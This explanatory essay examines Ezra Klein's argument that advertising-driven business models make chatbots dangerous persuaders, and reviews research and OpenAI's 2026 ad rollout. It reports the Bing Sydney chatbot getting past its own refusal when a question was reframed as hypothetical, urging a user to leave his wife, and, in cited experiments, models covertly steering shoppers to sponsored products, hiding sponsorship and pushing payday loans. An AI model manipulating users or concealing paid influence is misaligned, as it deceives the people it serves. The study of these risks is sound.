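# Ezra Klein's argument that the imminent danger of AI is the business model

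## What Klein argued, and what prompted it

In a New York Times column published on 26 February 2023, the American journalist Ezra Klein argued that the imminent danger of artificial intelligence (AI) lies in the business model behind it. A business model, the way a company earns money from a product, determines whose wishes the company has reason to serve. Klein reasoned that if advertising paid for chatbots, they would come to persuade users on behalf of advertisers.

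This account of the column is second-hand. It relies mostly on a mid-2023 interview in which Klein discussed the same points, so the order and wording of the steps are not his.

### The Sydney episode

In early February 2023, Microsoft released a test version of its search engine Bing with a built-in chatbot that used technology from OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT. The first reviews were positive. Kevin Roose, a technology columnist at The New York Times, wrote that the new Bing surpassed Google, but he took it back within a week, according to Newser.

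A conversation on the evening of 14 February changed his mind. Roose told The Ringer (2023) that he had seen screenshots from people testing the chatbot's limits, and that his own attempt lasted about two hours and ran to about 10,000 words. According to the transcript, which Mowshowitz (2023) went through in *AI #1*, Roose began with the chatbot's name and rules, then asked about its "shadow self", Carl Jung's term for the hidden part of a personality. The chatbot produced a list of destructive acts, which a stock refusal then replaced on the screen. When Roose asked again as a hypothetical, it produced another list, which included manipulating users into illegal or dangerous acts. Later he asked it for a secret. Axios' *Tech gurus call AI frightening, mind-blowing* (2023) reproduced the reply, in which the chatbot said that its name was Sydney and that it loved him. In further messages,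 it told Roose that he was unhappy in his marriage and should leave his wife.

The Times put the story on its front page, Fortune (2023) reported. Roose wrote that he had trouble sleeping afterwards. He also wrote that he no longer thought factual errors were the biggest problem with such systems (quoted in ChatGPT Is Eating the World, *NYT’s Kevin Roose receives disturbing chat from Bing ChatGPT; Microsoft announces changes*, 2023). He now worried that the technology would learn how to influence its users. In other exchanges that Mowshowitz collected, the chatbot argued about what year it was with a person who had asked where a film was showing, and compared an Associated Press reporter to Hitler. Microsoft soon limited users to five messages per conversation and fifty per day. Microsoft and OpenAI said that such feedback was one reason for testing in public, according to Fortune (2023).

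Not everyone was alarmed. Pirate Wires mocked the coverage, and McGregor (2023), in *How to Understand Large Language Models through Improv*, read the exchange as improvised theatre, with the chatbot playing along in the scene Roose had set. Mowshowitz thought much the same of the shadow-self questions. Mikhail Parakhin, a Microsoft executive, gave a more technical explanation, which the programmer Simon Willison recorded on his weblog. Parakhin said that if a user wrote rude or strange things for many turns, the model lost track of who had said what and began predicting the user's next line instead of answering. These explanations are more plausible than the idea that the chatbot was in love, but they don't resolve Roose's worry about influence, because a program can push a person towards a choice without wanting anything. John Gruber made roughly this point in Daring Fireball's *Bing, the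 Most Exciting Product in Tech* (2023), where he wrote that a chatbot that tries to talk people out of their marriages could, through machine learning, get good at whichever techniques succeed.

The commercial motives were also easy to see. According to Stratechery's *New Bing, and an Interview with Kevin Scott and Sam Altman*, Yusuf Mehdi, Microsoft's vice-president for search, listed the attractions of search at the launch as speed, timeliness and "a great business model". The pseudonymous writer Gwern, whom Mowshowitz quoted at length, guessed that Microsoft had hurried the chatbot out to get ahead of Google and cut into its profits from search advertising. Gwern was speculating about internal decisions, but the guess fits the state of the product. Willison noticed that Parakhin, who was explaining the rude replies, held the title of chief executive for advertising and web services.

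### Chiang's remark

Klein already had a way to frame this from a conversation on his podcast with Ted Chiang, the science fiction writer whose work inspired the film *Arrival*. They spoke in March 2021, the month in which Locus' *Blinks* (2021) listed the interview. Klein asked whether people should fear a superintelligent AI that copies itself, according to the University of Notre Dame's *Ted Chiang Publishes Article in New Yorker, Appears on Ezra Klein Show*. Chiang replied that he tended to think "most fears about A.I. are best understood as fears about capitalism", and said the same of most fears of technology. In his view, people worry about how capitalism will use a technology against them, and the two have become so entangled that it is hard to tell them apart. The blogger Jason Kottke quoted the passage in *Ted Chiang* (2021), and it has circulated since.

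Chiang developed the remark in a *New Yorker* essay of May 2023, part of which appears in Schneier on Security's *Ted Chiang on the Risks of AI* (2023). He asked readers to imagine an AI that is entirely obedient and keeps checking that it has understood its instructions, which is what many researchers hope to build. He argued that such a system could still do as much harm as the consulting firm McKinsey, by helping companies do things that make people's lives worse. He thought it would not help much for one developer to build a more principled version, because most companies would prefer the AI that puts shareholder value first. So Chiang's fear would remain even if researchers could make AI do exactly as it is told, because it also matters who gives the instructions.

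Klein's column added to the remark that states can misuse AI too, so capitalism is not the only thing to fear. He made a similar point in the 2023 interview with the careers charity 80,000 Hours, saying that national security agencies tend to think more about dominance over other countries than about risk to the population. An agency that learned how dangerous AI could be might want more of it than other countries have.

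Klein thought that fascination with what AI can do had crowded out the plainer questions of how people will use it and who will decide. In the interview, he said that AI ethics researchers worried about biased algorithms and misinformation, while people concerned with existential risk worried about human extinction. He described "a little bit of a weird forgotten middle" between them, which was how everybody was going to make money and how the race to do so would affect the technology. Rob Wiblin, the interviewer, objected that people worried about extinction often did blame competition between companies. Klein granted that they had come to recognise the race, but still thought they were uncomfortable criticising business models and wealthy people.

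Klein argued that the power to make decisions about AI had moved from the laboratories to their parent companies and major investors. He doubted that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, would keep his job for long if he announced that the work had gone too far.

### The argument in steps

Reconstructed from these statements, the argument runs as follows.

1. Companies are competing to build chatbots for the general public. The chatbots are costly, so the companies need revenue.
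2. Advertising will supply much of that revenue.
3. Advertisers pay for changed behaviour, so companies that live on advertising will improve their systems at changing it.
4. Chatbots suit this work, because they converse, seem human and learn about the user.
5. Persuasion on behalf of paying clients is therefore a nearer danger than a chatbot with strange desires.

In the interview, Klein spoke most about competition. He argued that the world will get the kinds of AI that win customers quickly and look profitable. For example, he thought AlphaFold, a Google DeepMind system that predicts the shapes of proteins, was potentially better for humanity than another chatbot but much less interesting to investors. If there is a short path to huge profits, he argued, companies will take it and cut corners. In his view, the expense of AI makes this worse because it forced OpenAI to attach itself to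 Microsoft and DeepMind to Google.

Klein's premise that advertising would fund chatbots was a forecast. Companies could instead charge subscriptions or sell their models to other businesses. Klein said only that when people talk about AI business models they mostly have advertising in mind, and that he did too. The forecast was reasonable in February 2023, because the first big chatbot race was between two search engines, and search engines depend on advertising for revenue.

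Klein's argument depends much more on the step from selling advertisements to changing behaviour, but there was a less dramatic forecast. A few weeks before the column, Oded Netzer of Columbia Business School told Marketplace (2023) that sponsored links would matter less in a chatbot and that advertising would probably return to the display model, in which an advertisement sits next to an article. This is sponsored placement, in which paid material appears beside an answer or first in a list without changing the answer's wording. Klein feared commercial persuasion, in which a chatbot uses its own words to steer a user towards a product that someone has paid to promote. A company could earn a great deal from sponsored placement without using commercial persuasion.

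The usual way for it to go further would be through measurement. A company could record which replies come before a purchase and train its model to produce more like them. Over many rounds, the chatbot would get better at selling and learn whatever works, including flattery, even if nobody at the company had decided it should flatter. Gruber worries about learned techniques like these, and here advertisers would pay more for a chatbot that used them. A rival that held back would lose those advertisers.

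In discussing how chatbots could manipulate people, Klein mentioned Replika, an app that offers an artificial companion, and Pi, a chatbot from the start-up Inflection AI that he found very pleasant to talk to. He imagined such systems building a relationship with a person over a long time, learning about them, and then using what they had learned to manipulate what the person did. He found that "pretty scary", and said that if he were king nobody could make money from using AI to manipulate consumers. Manipulation here means influence that works by hiding its purpose or exploiting a weakness, as distinct from open persuasion. Klein also thought chatbots well suited to bullshit in the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's sense of speech made without regard to whether it is true. He did not connect this to advertising there, but such speech can plainly still sell things.

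Klein's conclusion is comparative and leaves room for other dangers. He called the whole subject "almost unbearably speculative" and declined to rank one harm above the rest. One of his examples of a bad business model did not involve advertising. It was a trading fund that gives an AI system market data and a set of tools, then leaves it to make as much money as it can.

Three predictions follow from Klein's argument. They are best considered separately because the early ones can come true even if the later ones fail.

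- **Advertising will come to chatbots.** It reached ChatGPT in February 2026, to the dismay of groups such as CIPPIC, a Canadian internet policy clinic.
- **Advertising will shape what chatbots say.** Sponsored placement alone would not bear this out. The answers themselves would have to bend towards the advertiser, in what they recommend, what they leave out or how they put it.
- **Users will be moved without noticing.** If people recognise a sales pitch and discount it, then commercial persuasion is an annoyance, closer to a pushy shop assistant than to the danger Klein described.

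### What Klein said later

In April 2023 Klein returned to the human manner of chatbots in another column, asking whether people want a world full of AI systems made to seem human. He insisted that seeming human is "a design decision, not an emergent property of machine-learning code". A company can tune a system to give dull answers full of caveats, or it can give the system a sparkling personality that becomes part of people's emotional lives. This strengthens his argument about the business model, because if human-likeness is a choice, the chatbot's source of revenue affects that choice. Earlier, during the Sydney episode, Willison (2023) had posted a line from the journalist Benj Edwards, who complained that it was "deeply manipulative" to give people the impression that Bing had feelings.

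Klein overstated his argument a little. Parakhin's explanation suggests that Microsoft had not planned Sydney's outbursts, and a model that learns from human writing will tend to sound human unless someone restrains it. The company does decide how much to restrain it, and Microsoft showed with its message limits that it could do so within days. But a company that sells attention has a financial incentive to restrain an engaging personality less. Ben Thompson, who writes the technology newsletter Stratechery, wrote that Bing's search feature had not impressed him but that his two hours of conversation with the chatbot had.

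By the end of 2025 Klein was making the point more broadly. In a much-quoted remark on the podcast *The Last Invention*, he said that alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue what people actually want, is "not first and foremost a question of black box algorithms" but of markets, geopolitics and corporations, all of which he said are already out of line with human flourishing. Longview, which makes the podcast, lists the episode under 19 December, and Mills and Boll, in *Ezra Klein on the Uncertain Politics of A.I*, introduce it as a conversation about the promises and risks of advanced AI and the government's role. The quotation comes from a machine-made transcript, StationLM's *Ezra Klein on the Uncertain Politics of A.I* (2025), which misspells several names, so individual words may be wrong, but Klein spent several sentences on the point and his meaning is clear.

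Klein was answering a remark about Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, and others who fear AI but build it anyway because they think a careful developer should get there first. He did not doubt that they care, but he thought they had persuaded themselves of what their investors and regulators needed them to believe. He said policymakers want AI to be fast, safe and American, but put beating China first whenever those aims conflict.

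Advertisers are missing from that passage. Klein now blames states as well as companies, though states were only an addendum to his 2023 argument, and he attributes the pressure to competition in general. Elsewhere in the episode he returns to the older worry, saying that fifteen years of companies competing for engagement should put anyone off releasing human-like chatbots on children. He also predicts that AI will take over intimate relationships before it takes over the economy. In a 2026 column, quoted in the open letter *Dear Ezra Klein*, he wrote that AI is not a passive tool and is already reshaping the people who use it. His February 2023 argument depends on someone paying for a sentence in a chatbot's answer. The later argument is harder to disprove, because a race between companies and countries can do damage even if that never happens.

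## Can a chatbot be made to sell, and do users notice?

Klein feared that chatbots would steer people towards whatever advertisers paid for, without people noticing. In early 2026, researchers tested this on shoppers. Shoppers' choices changed little when a chatbot only put sponsored products at the top of its list. Instructing the chatbot to sell those products changed a large share of choices, and most shoppers did not notice the steering.

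### How money reaches the answer

A company can sell advertisers four things. Two are forms of sponsored placement, namely space beside the answer and the top place in a list of options. OpenAI's principle of answer independence, under which advertisements do not influence ChatGPT's answers, would limit OpenAI to these two. The third is an instruction to the model to favour certain products, usually given in the system prompt, a text that the company puts before every conversation and that users do not see. The fourth is training on sales or engagement, which teaches the model to sell without any instruction.

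*Truthful Aggregation of LLMs with an Application to Online Advertising* (2024) describes an auction for influence over the wording of a chatbot's reply. Each advertiser supplies a language model, or a formula that scores possible replies, to represent its wishes. The auctioneer looks for a reply that helps the user and also scores well with the advertisers. In the paper's example, a user asks how to learn a musical instrument online, and the reply suggests online lessons and names MusicMastery, one of two advertisers, as a place to take them. Because the advertisement is part of the advice, users can't scroll past it as they would a banner.

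*Ad Insertion in LLM-Generated Responses* (2026) deals with a practical obstacle to such schemes. Advertisers on a search engine bid on keywords, but a user's wishes keep changing during a conversation, so it is harder to know what to bid on. *Ads that Talk Back* (2024) had predicted that chatbots would become the next medium for targeted advertising, and noted that neither Google nor OpenAI forbade using its models for this. It warned that such advertisements could affect what people believe and how they plan, as well as what they buy.

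### The e-book experiment

The most direct evidence on shoppers comes from *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026). They recruited 2,012 US e-book readers and asked each to choose one book to receive afterwards, from a catalogue of 5,495 Kindle titles. Their software secretly marked a random fifth of the books on display as sponsored, so sponsored books were no better or worse than the others on average, and a person choosing blindly would pick one about 20% of the time.

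Some participants used an ordinary search page with sponsored titles at the top. The rest talked to a chatbot that ran on one of five models: Claude Opus 4.5, DeepSeek v3.2, Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5.2 or Qwen3 235b. The researchers varied the chatbot's instructions and what participants knew about them, with these results:

| Condition | Chose a sponsored book | Per 1,000 shoppers | Detection accuracy |
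|---|---|---|---|
| Search page, sponsored books at the top | 22.4% | 224 | 2.9% |
| Chatbot, sponsored books first, neutral wording | 26.8% | 268 | 3.6% |
| Chatbot with instructions to persuade | 61.2% | 612 | 17.9% |
| The same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 555 | 35.1% |
| Chatbot with instructions to persuade and hide it | 40.7% | 407 | 9.5% |

Moving from a search page to a chatbot had little effect by itself. The 4.4-point difference between placement on the search page and placement in the chatbot was not statistically significant, although the researchers had sized the study to detect differences of about ten points, so it could have missed a smaller one. Telling the chatbot to persuade had a much larger effect. Among 1,000 shoppers, 344 more would choose a sponsored book than with a chatbot that only listed those books first, and 388 more than with the search page.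 The five models did not differ significantly from one another, so a company that decided its chatbot should sell would not need an unusually persuasive model.

After choosing, participants said whether they had noticed any bias and, if so, which books they thought the system had promoted. Detection accuracy is the share of the books each participant named that were actually sponsored, with a zero for anyone who noticed no bias. The 17.9% is therefore not the share of people who noticed bias, which was 22.3% when the chatbot tried to persuade and 14.6% when it also hid its purpose. Most people noticed no bias, but those who did were usually right about which books the chatbot was promoting.

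Salvi and colleagues also found that the models used superlatives and emotional language in almost all descriptions of sponsored books but rarely in the others. The sponsored descriptions were also 67 words longer. Outright false claims were uncommon. The techniques that best predicted a sale were attaching caveats to the other books and describing them in a flat, cursory way. Because the models chose their own techniques, the researchers could not be sure that these caused the sales. But they may help explain why so few people noticed the promotion, since a shopper can spot gushing praise but can't know that a dull description could have been a good one.

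Participants could then give up the book for a dollar. Between 30.3% and 38.7% kept it, with no significant difference between conditions. The researchers took this as a sign that the models had produced real conviction, but it is a weak one. The average book in the catalogue cost $7.40, yet around two-thirds of participants preferred the dollar, so most of them probably did not care much which book they had picked. When the researchers revealed the sponsorship and offered the swap again, the share who kept their book fell by about 5 points in each of the three persuasion groups, a net loss of roughly one in seven of those who had kept it. In the search group, the share fell by 1.2 points, which was not significant.

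The stakes were low, and people might resist more when spending their own money on a laptop or choosing a loan. But the experiment could understate what a real advertiser would achieve, because the researchers assigned sponsorship at random, while an advertiser would pay to reach people who already leaned towards its product.

### Models with a gentler instruction

The e-book sellers were told to persuade, but *Ads in AI Chatbots?* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gave 23 models a weaker instruction. Each model acted as a booking assistant, with a system prompt that encouraged but did not require it to prioritise flights from sponsoring airlines. When a simulated customer asked for a recommendation, the model had to choose between a cheap flight and a sponsored one at nearly twice the price.

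Of the 23 models, 18 recommended the expensive flight more than half the time. Grok 4.1 Fast did so in 83% of trials, GPT-5.1 in 50% and Claude 4.5 Opus in 28%. On average, the models recommended it more often to customers who seemed well off (64.1%) than to customers who seemed poor (48.6%). When a customer asked to book with a particular airline, every model sometimes mentioned a sponsored alternative, and on average the models didn't mention the sponsorship in 65% of those replies. The researchers detected no false statements about either flight, so checking the facts in an answer would not have exposed the bias.

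The researchers also tested a harmful product. A customer in financial trouble asked for advice while the system prompt promoted payday lenders. Claude 4.5 Opus almost never recommended the loans, while every other model in this test did so at least 60% of the time. But when the same Claude model mentioned a sponsored flight, it almost never disclosed the sponsorship.

Some of the results were more encouraging. When a student brought a maths problem, every model solved it instead of sending the student to a sponsored tutoring service, though many also mentioned the service. Most models also favoured the customer more when the prompt told them to serve only the customer. GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 Mini were exceptions, and their rate of recommending the sponsored flight was often still above 90%. Newer models have replaced those tested and may behave differently.

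*Just Ask for a Table* (2026) repeated the experiments on twelve models and found that a user's request of about thirty tokens (words or parts of words) removed the preference for sponsored products in every model, though harmful products remained a problem. But users will only make that request if they suspect something, and in the e-book experiment fewer than one in four suspected anything without a warning.

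### Training on sales

A company could also skip the instruction and train its model on results. El and Zou (2025) tried this in *Moloch's Bargain* with two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B. The models wrote competing sales pitches for about a thousand electronics products from Amazon. Twenty simulated customers, all played by GPT-4o-mini, commented on each pair of pitches and picked the one they preferred. One training method taught the model to imitate the winning pitches, and the other also taught it to predict the customers' comments.

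After Llama was trained with the comments, its pitches beat those of the untrained model in about 56% of match-ups on products it had not seen before. Human judges also preferred the trained model's pitches, in 520 of 925 comparisons. The share of its pitches that misrepresented the product rose from 2.28% to 2.60%, although it was instructed to be truthful. In one of the paper's examples, a trained model advertised a watch case as silicone when the listing did not mention silicone.

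The paper's abstract makes this sound more dramatic by pairing a 6.3% increase in sales with a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing, although the two figures come from different training methods. The 14.0% is the relative increase from 2.28% to 2.60%, or about three more misleading pitches in every thousand. Qwen sold hardly any better after the same training, but its rate of misrepresentation still rose from 0.91% to 1.27%, so getting better at selling cannot be the whole explanation for the dishonesty.

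El and Zou also had the models write social media posts for simulated readers. This is a rough stand-in for engagement optimisation, which is training or designing a product so that people use it more. Disinformation in Qwen's posts rose from 1.66% to 4.79% when the training included readers' comments, but in Llama's it fell from 7.78% to 5.53%. Training on an audience's approval can evidently make a model less honest, but in these tests the changes were mostly small and did not always go the same way. A large chatbot company would have real purchases to learn from and could repeat the training many times, so the effect could grow, though we can't tell from this experiment by how much.

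### Whether disclosure helps

The obvious remedy, disclosing to users that content is paid for or meant to persuade, barely helped in the e-book experiment. Participants who saw a warning and labels chose a sponsored book 55.5% of the time, compared with 61.2% without them, and the difference was not statistically significant.

*Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, 2026) reports a much larger effect. In the study, 1,500 British adults talked with a chatbot that argued for a policy. Without any disclosure, the conversation moved their views by 12.6 points on a 100-point scale. A prominent label identifying the chatbot as AI made no difference (13.1 points), unsurprisingly, since at least 98% of participants in every group knew they were talking to an AI. But when a card also quoted the chatbot's instructions, including the position it would argue for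 and the order to conceal its aim, the shift fell to 6.3 points.

One reason for the difference may be that the card told people more. Shoppers who see a "Sponsored" label learn that someone has paid to promote a book, but not that the chatbot will run down the other books to sell it. The card explained this method. A result from Salvi and colleagues fits this explanation. After the researchers revealed everything, participants who had seen labels gave up their books about as often as those who had not, so they had apparently still learned something new.

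The subject probably mattered too. People often have opinions about policies and can argue back, and those who read the card did so more. A shopper looking at five unfamiliar novels has little to argue with and loses almost nothing by taking the suggestion. Some may have seen the label and wanted the book anyway, which would not be a failure of disclosure. The e-book comparison is also inexact, because the group with labels took part about two weeks after the group without them. The study could easily have missed a modest benefit from the labels, too. A shopping chatbot that displayed its sales instructions might well lose more of its influence than one with a label, but neither experiment tested that.

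Companies have little reason to volunteer such a card, because one that disclosed more than its rivals could lose sales and goodwill. *Monetizing Intelligence* (2026) cites an experiment by Qin and colleagues in which users trusted the AI less when a product they had asked for carried an advertising disclosure, because the AI seemed less neutral. In the British experiment, people who read the card rated the chatbot as colder and supported stronger penalties for the campaign behind it.

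### Open argument and slow influence

Most research on AI persuasion concerns politics. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) tested AI systems against 56 elite debaters, who had prepared for hours and could win up to £1,000. The AI moved people's views by 4.6 points more than the debaters did. It was also more than three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations for Save the Children. Its advantage seems to come from writing more text, faster. The AI's replies averaged 294 words and arrived almost at once, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers limited the AI to human length and speed, it only tied with debaters who had received extra coaching.

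These effects can last and change behaviour. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025) found that between 36% and 42% of the shift in opinion from a conversation remained a month later, and *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) found sizeable effects on people's actions as well as their opinions. As with the e-books, the instruction mattered more than the format. In *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (2025), models changed people's views when told to argue a side, but conversations that only gave information had no detectable effect.

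In all these experiments, the persuasion came in concentrated conversations that the researchers had arranged. Klein feared slower persuasion, built on a long relationship. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) came closer to testing that in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*. They randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups. The first used a chatbot that covertly argued against the user's view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up. The second used an unmodified chatbot, and the third used an unmodified chatbot and then had one openly persuasive conversation. Eight weeks of covert argument moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, while the single open conversation moved it by 0.36. On a yes-or-no question about the policy, the shifts were 1 and 21 percentage points, respectively.

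This is strong evidence against the idea that a chatbot can easily change people's minds gradually, at least on a question where they already have a view. The e-book results partly support this, since instructing the chatbot to hide its sales pitch cut the share of sponsored choices from 61.2% to 40.7%. Having to stay unnoticed apparently makes a chatbot much less persuasive. Velez and colleagues conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the risk to democracy, because a chatbot cannot force anyone to sit through an argument.

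Others doubt that persuasion in the laboratory carries over to the real world. In *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, Simon (2026) accepts that the models can persuade but thinks turning that into real influence may be harder. In *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, Tadepalli (2026) argues that every political campaign and intelligence agency can now use these systems, but that there is still no evidence that they work outside studies.

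These doubts apply less to shopping. A chatbot can promote a political view only when the subject comes up or a user is willing to listen, whereas shoppers ask it what to buy, often without a firm preference. Small effects can also be worth paying for. Campaigns buy advertisements, even though research cited in *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* found that they moved vote choice by 0.7 points, an effect the researchers could not distinguish from zero. Eight weeks is also short for the kind of relationship Klein had in mind. But the evidence for slow, unseen influence is still thin, and there is much better evidence that a chatbot can steer someone who has just asked it for a recommendation.

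## How advertising entered chatbots, 2023 to 2026

Klein's first prediction, that advertising would come to chatbots, proved right within three years. Advertisements appeared in Microsoft's AI search in 2023 and in ChatGPT in February 2026. OpenAI puts them below ChatGPT's answers and picks them with a separate system, so they are sponsored placements. Since September 2026 the company has also been testing advertisements that users can talk to.

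### From search engines to ChatGPT

Microsoft and Google already sold search advertising, so they had the least to change. Microsoft was testing advertisements in Bing's chat by the end of March 2023, about a month after Klein's column. The marketing company Ryze now lists Microsoft's Copilot chatbot among the places to buy advertising. Google put advertisements into AI Overviews, the AI-written summaries in its search results. It had a large advertising business to protect, which Fortune (2026) put at $265 billion a year. As of January 2026, Google had kept advertisements out of its separate chatbot, Gemini.

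In late 2024 Perplexity, a start-up with an AI search engine, began selling sponsored follow-up questions, which users could click to get an answer from Perplexity's own system. It later stopped selling ads.

OpenAI was reluctant at first. In 2024 Altman called the combination of ads and AI "uniquely unsettling", and that May he described advertising as "a last resort", according to Windpress' *AI enters the auction* (2026). According to the marketing firm Growl, he was "not totally against it" by mid-2025, and that October he told Stratechery that Instagram's advertisements had changed his mind.

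On 16 January 2026 OpenAI announced that it would test advertisements in the United States on the free version of ChatGPT and on Go, an $8-a-month subscription. The test began on 9 February with logged-in adults. Axios' *OpenAI tests ads in ChatGPT* (2026) gives the example of a user who asks for recipe ideas and sees an advertisement for grocery delivery after the answer. Subscribers to more expensive plans see no advertisements, and free users can turn them off if they accept fewer messages a day.

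Anthropic decided that month to keep its chatbot Claude free of advertisements, and it ran Super Bowl commercials that mocked ads in chatbots. Altman called the company "dishonest" and accused it of making an expensive product for "rich people", according to Ammon News' *OpenAI COO says ads will be 'an iterative process'*. He added that more Texans used ChatGPT for free than people in the United States used Claude. Aesop Academy (2026) called this a strategic split, with OpenAI becoming a media company. So competition has not pushed every developer into advertising, at least not one that can earn its money elsewhere.

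### How much money it brings in

At first OpenAI sold its advertisements through its own staff and through agencies. In May 2026 it added a tool that lets businesses buy them directly. Axios' *OpenAI launches self-serve ad platform* (2026) reported that the company was aiming for $2.5 billion in advertising revenue in 2026 and $100 billion by 2030.

On 31 August, in *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026), OpenAI announced that advertising had reached an annualised run rate of $1 billion (recent revenue scaled up to a full year), with tens of thousands of advertisers. OpenAI put the number of countries involved at "over 40", while EconoTimes, in *OpenAI Keeps ChatGPT Ads Outside Its Answer Generation System* (2026), put it at 89 in October. Part of the gap may be real growth, because OpenAI also opened direct sales across India, Europe, the Middle East and North Africa on the day of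 the announcement.

Sarah Friar, OpenAI's finance chief, gave the latest figure at an industry event in early December. According to EconoTimes' *Sarah Friar Says ChatGPT Ads Reached $3 Billion Annualized Run Rate* (2026), she said the annualized run rate of ChatGPT ads was $2 billion before the holiday season and rose to $3 billion after Cyber Monday, the online shopping day on 30 November. Brands spend heavily around that day, so the $2 billion is probably a better guide to an ordinary month.

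Advertising is a small part of OpenAI's income. Mills (2026) reported in *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported* that the company's total annualised revenue was about $50 billion in October, and Ammon News' *OpenAI's annualized revenue reportedly hovers at $50B* gave much the same figure for the end of November. Advertising therefore supplied about 4% of revenue before the holidays and 6% at the peak. In Klein's argument, advertising supplies much of the money for chatbots, but it does not yet do so at OpenAI.

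OpenAI will probably miss its advertising target for 2026. Even if the run rate had been $1 billion from the launch to the end of August and $3 billion after that, the year's total would be only about $1.6 billion. The 2030 target of $100 billion is more than thirty times the Cyber Monday rate. ChatGPT has over a billion weekly users, so the August rate amounted to roughly a dollar per user per year. The 2030 target would require about $100 for each of today's users. To approach that, OpenAI would have to show many more advertisements or make each one much better at producing sales.

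### What OpenAI promised

In January 2026, OpenAI set out five principles for advertising in *Our approach to advertising and expanding access to ChatGPT*. The first, mission alignment, is that advertising must serve the company's mission and make AI more accessible. The second, answer independence, is that "Ads do not influence the answers ChatGPT gives you." OpenAI says it optimises answers for what is most helpful to the user, and always labels advertisements and keeps them separate. The third, conversation privacy, is that OpenAI keeps chats private from advertisers and never sells them users' data. The fourth, choice and control, is that users can turn off personalisation, clear the data used for advertisements or pay for an ad-free version. The fifth, long-term value, ranks users' trust and experience above revenue and includes the sentence "We do not optimize for time spent in ChatGPT."

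OpenAI's promise about time spent does not cover how often people visit. In *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for*, OpenAI wrote that it did not measure success by time spent or clicks, but did pay attention to whether people returned daily, weekly or monthly. A company that works to raise the number of daily visits is still optimising for engagement, even if each visit is short, and every visit is another chance to show an advertisement.

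When the test began in February, OpenAI restated the five principles in *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026) but left out the sentence about time spent. The omission does not show that OpenAI has dropped the promise, because it also referred back to the January principles and said it was putting them into practice. A column in Advisor Perspectives (2026) had already singled out the promise as hard to keep. CIPPIC offered a cynic's translation, in which OpenAI would optimise for retention, then sales, then revenue per user.

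### How ChatGPT picks an advertisement

In October 2026, EconoTimes reported that one set of models writes the answer to a user's message and that the advertising system has its own models and code.

1. It turns the conversation into search queries and into embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent meaning. It uses both to find advertisements that might fit.
2. A language model interprets the conversation and nominates candidates.
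3. Filters check each candidate for eligibility, relevance and engagement. They also apply OpenAI's policies and the advertiser's targeting and budget, and remove duplicates.
4. An auction decides the placement and the price.
5. A final check drops any advertisement that is inappropriate or has arrived too late.
6. The advertisement appears below the reply, with a neutral introduction that another model has written.

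Osmundson (2026) noted in *OpenAI Details How ChatGPT's LLM Ad Stack Selects And Serves Ads* that the nominating model has to infer what a person wants over several messages. Advertisers can suggest which conversations suit their products, but they can't reserve a keyword.

*Ads in ChatGPT*, OpenAI's help page for advertisers, describes the auction as relevance-weighted and second-price. In such an auction, the seller usually multiplies each bid by a relevance score, and the winner pays just enough to stay ahead of the runner-up. Suppose a hotel chain bids $5 a click with a relevance score of 0.4, and a small guesthouse bids $3 with a score of 0.9. The guesthouse wins by 2.7 to 2 and pays about $2.22 a click, the lowest bid that would have matched the chain. A more relevant ad can therefore win with a lower bid, though a high enough bid can make up for low relevance. In February OpenAI had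 said only that it would show the most relevant ad first.

OpenAI also says it does not show ads near sensitive topics such as health and politics, or to users who say they are under 18 or who it predicts are under 18. Communicate reported that OpenAI's managers rank user trust first, followed by user value, advertiser value and revenue, and that they intend to reject ads that feel intrusive or too personal.

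### What the separation leaves open

If the system works as described, an advertiser cannot buy a sentence in ChatGPT's answer, and the model that writes the answer gets no information about who has bid. The separation also keeps a fault in the advertising system from delaying the reply. This makes the description more believable, because OpenAI would have an engineering reason to build it this way even without the promise.

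The conversation still shapes which advertisement a person sees. Unless users turn personalisation off, OpenAI can also draw on their past chats and their earlier responses to advertisements. Advertisers receive only totals, such as numbers of views and clicks, but they don't need to read a conversation to benefit from it. Someone who tells ChatGPT why they are unhappy with their job may see an advertisement for a training course, without the company that sells the course learning their name. The privacy principle limits what OpenAI passes on to advertisers, but it allows OpenAI to use the conversation to choose advertisements.

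OpenAI can now also collect much of the data that would make the danger Klein describes possible. By August, most campaigns were billed by the click or aimed at outcomes such as purchases, and many advertisers had installed tools that tell OpenAI what people do on their websites after clicking. OpenAI currently uses these results to choose advertisements better. The danger would come from using them to train the model that writes the answers. OpenAI's principle of answer independence forbids this. Although the advertising system and the model run on separate code, the company owns both and could move data from one to the other.

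Advertising could also influence answers more subtly if OpenAI trained ChatGPT to end its replies with suggestions that lead towards shopping, such as offering to compare mattresses after a question about back pain. No advertiser would have paid for the suggestion, and some users would find it helpful, but it would create more places to put advertisements. This might not break OpenAI's principle, which concerns the influence of advertisements on answers and may not cover the influence of the advertising business as a whole.

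Outsiders can check some of this. In April, AI Beat (2026) summarised an analysis that used the data reaching a user's browser to work out how the advertisements were delivered. They arrived in the same stream as the answer, but as distinct objects that the page could display separately. This supports OpenAI's claim that it keeps the two apart on the screen, but it doesn't show how the model came to write the answer. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, in *OpenAI's New Business Model*, pointed out that users can't audit whether OpenAI has tweaked the replies to favour a product, because they have no access to the training data or fine-tuning.

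### Advertisements that talk

OpenAI hinted at conversational advertisements in its January announcement, which showed a traveller looking at a sponsored listing for cottages in Santa Fe and then asking questions about it. Claw Times described an early format of this kind, using a chatbot for the British chemist Boots as its example. OpenAI announced a test of Sponsored Agents on 16 September 2026 in *Reimagining advertising with AI*. A user who clicks an advertisement can chat with an AI agent that the business sponsors.

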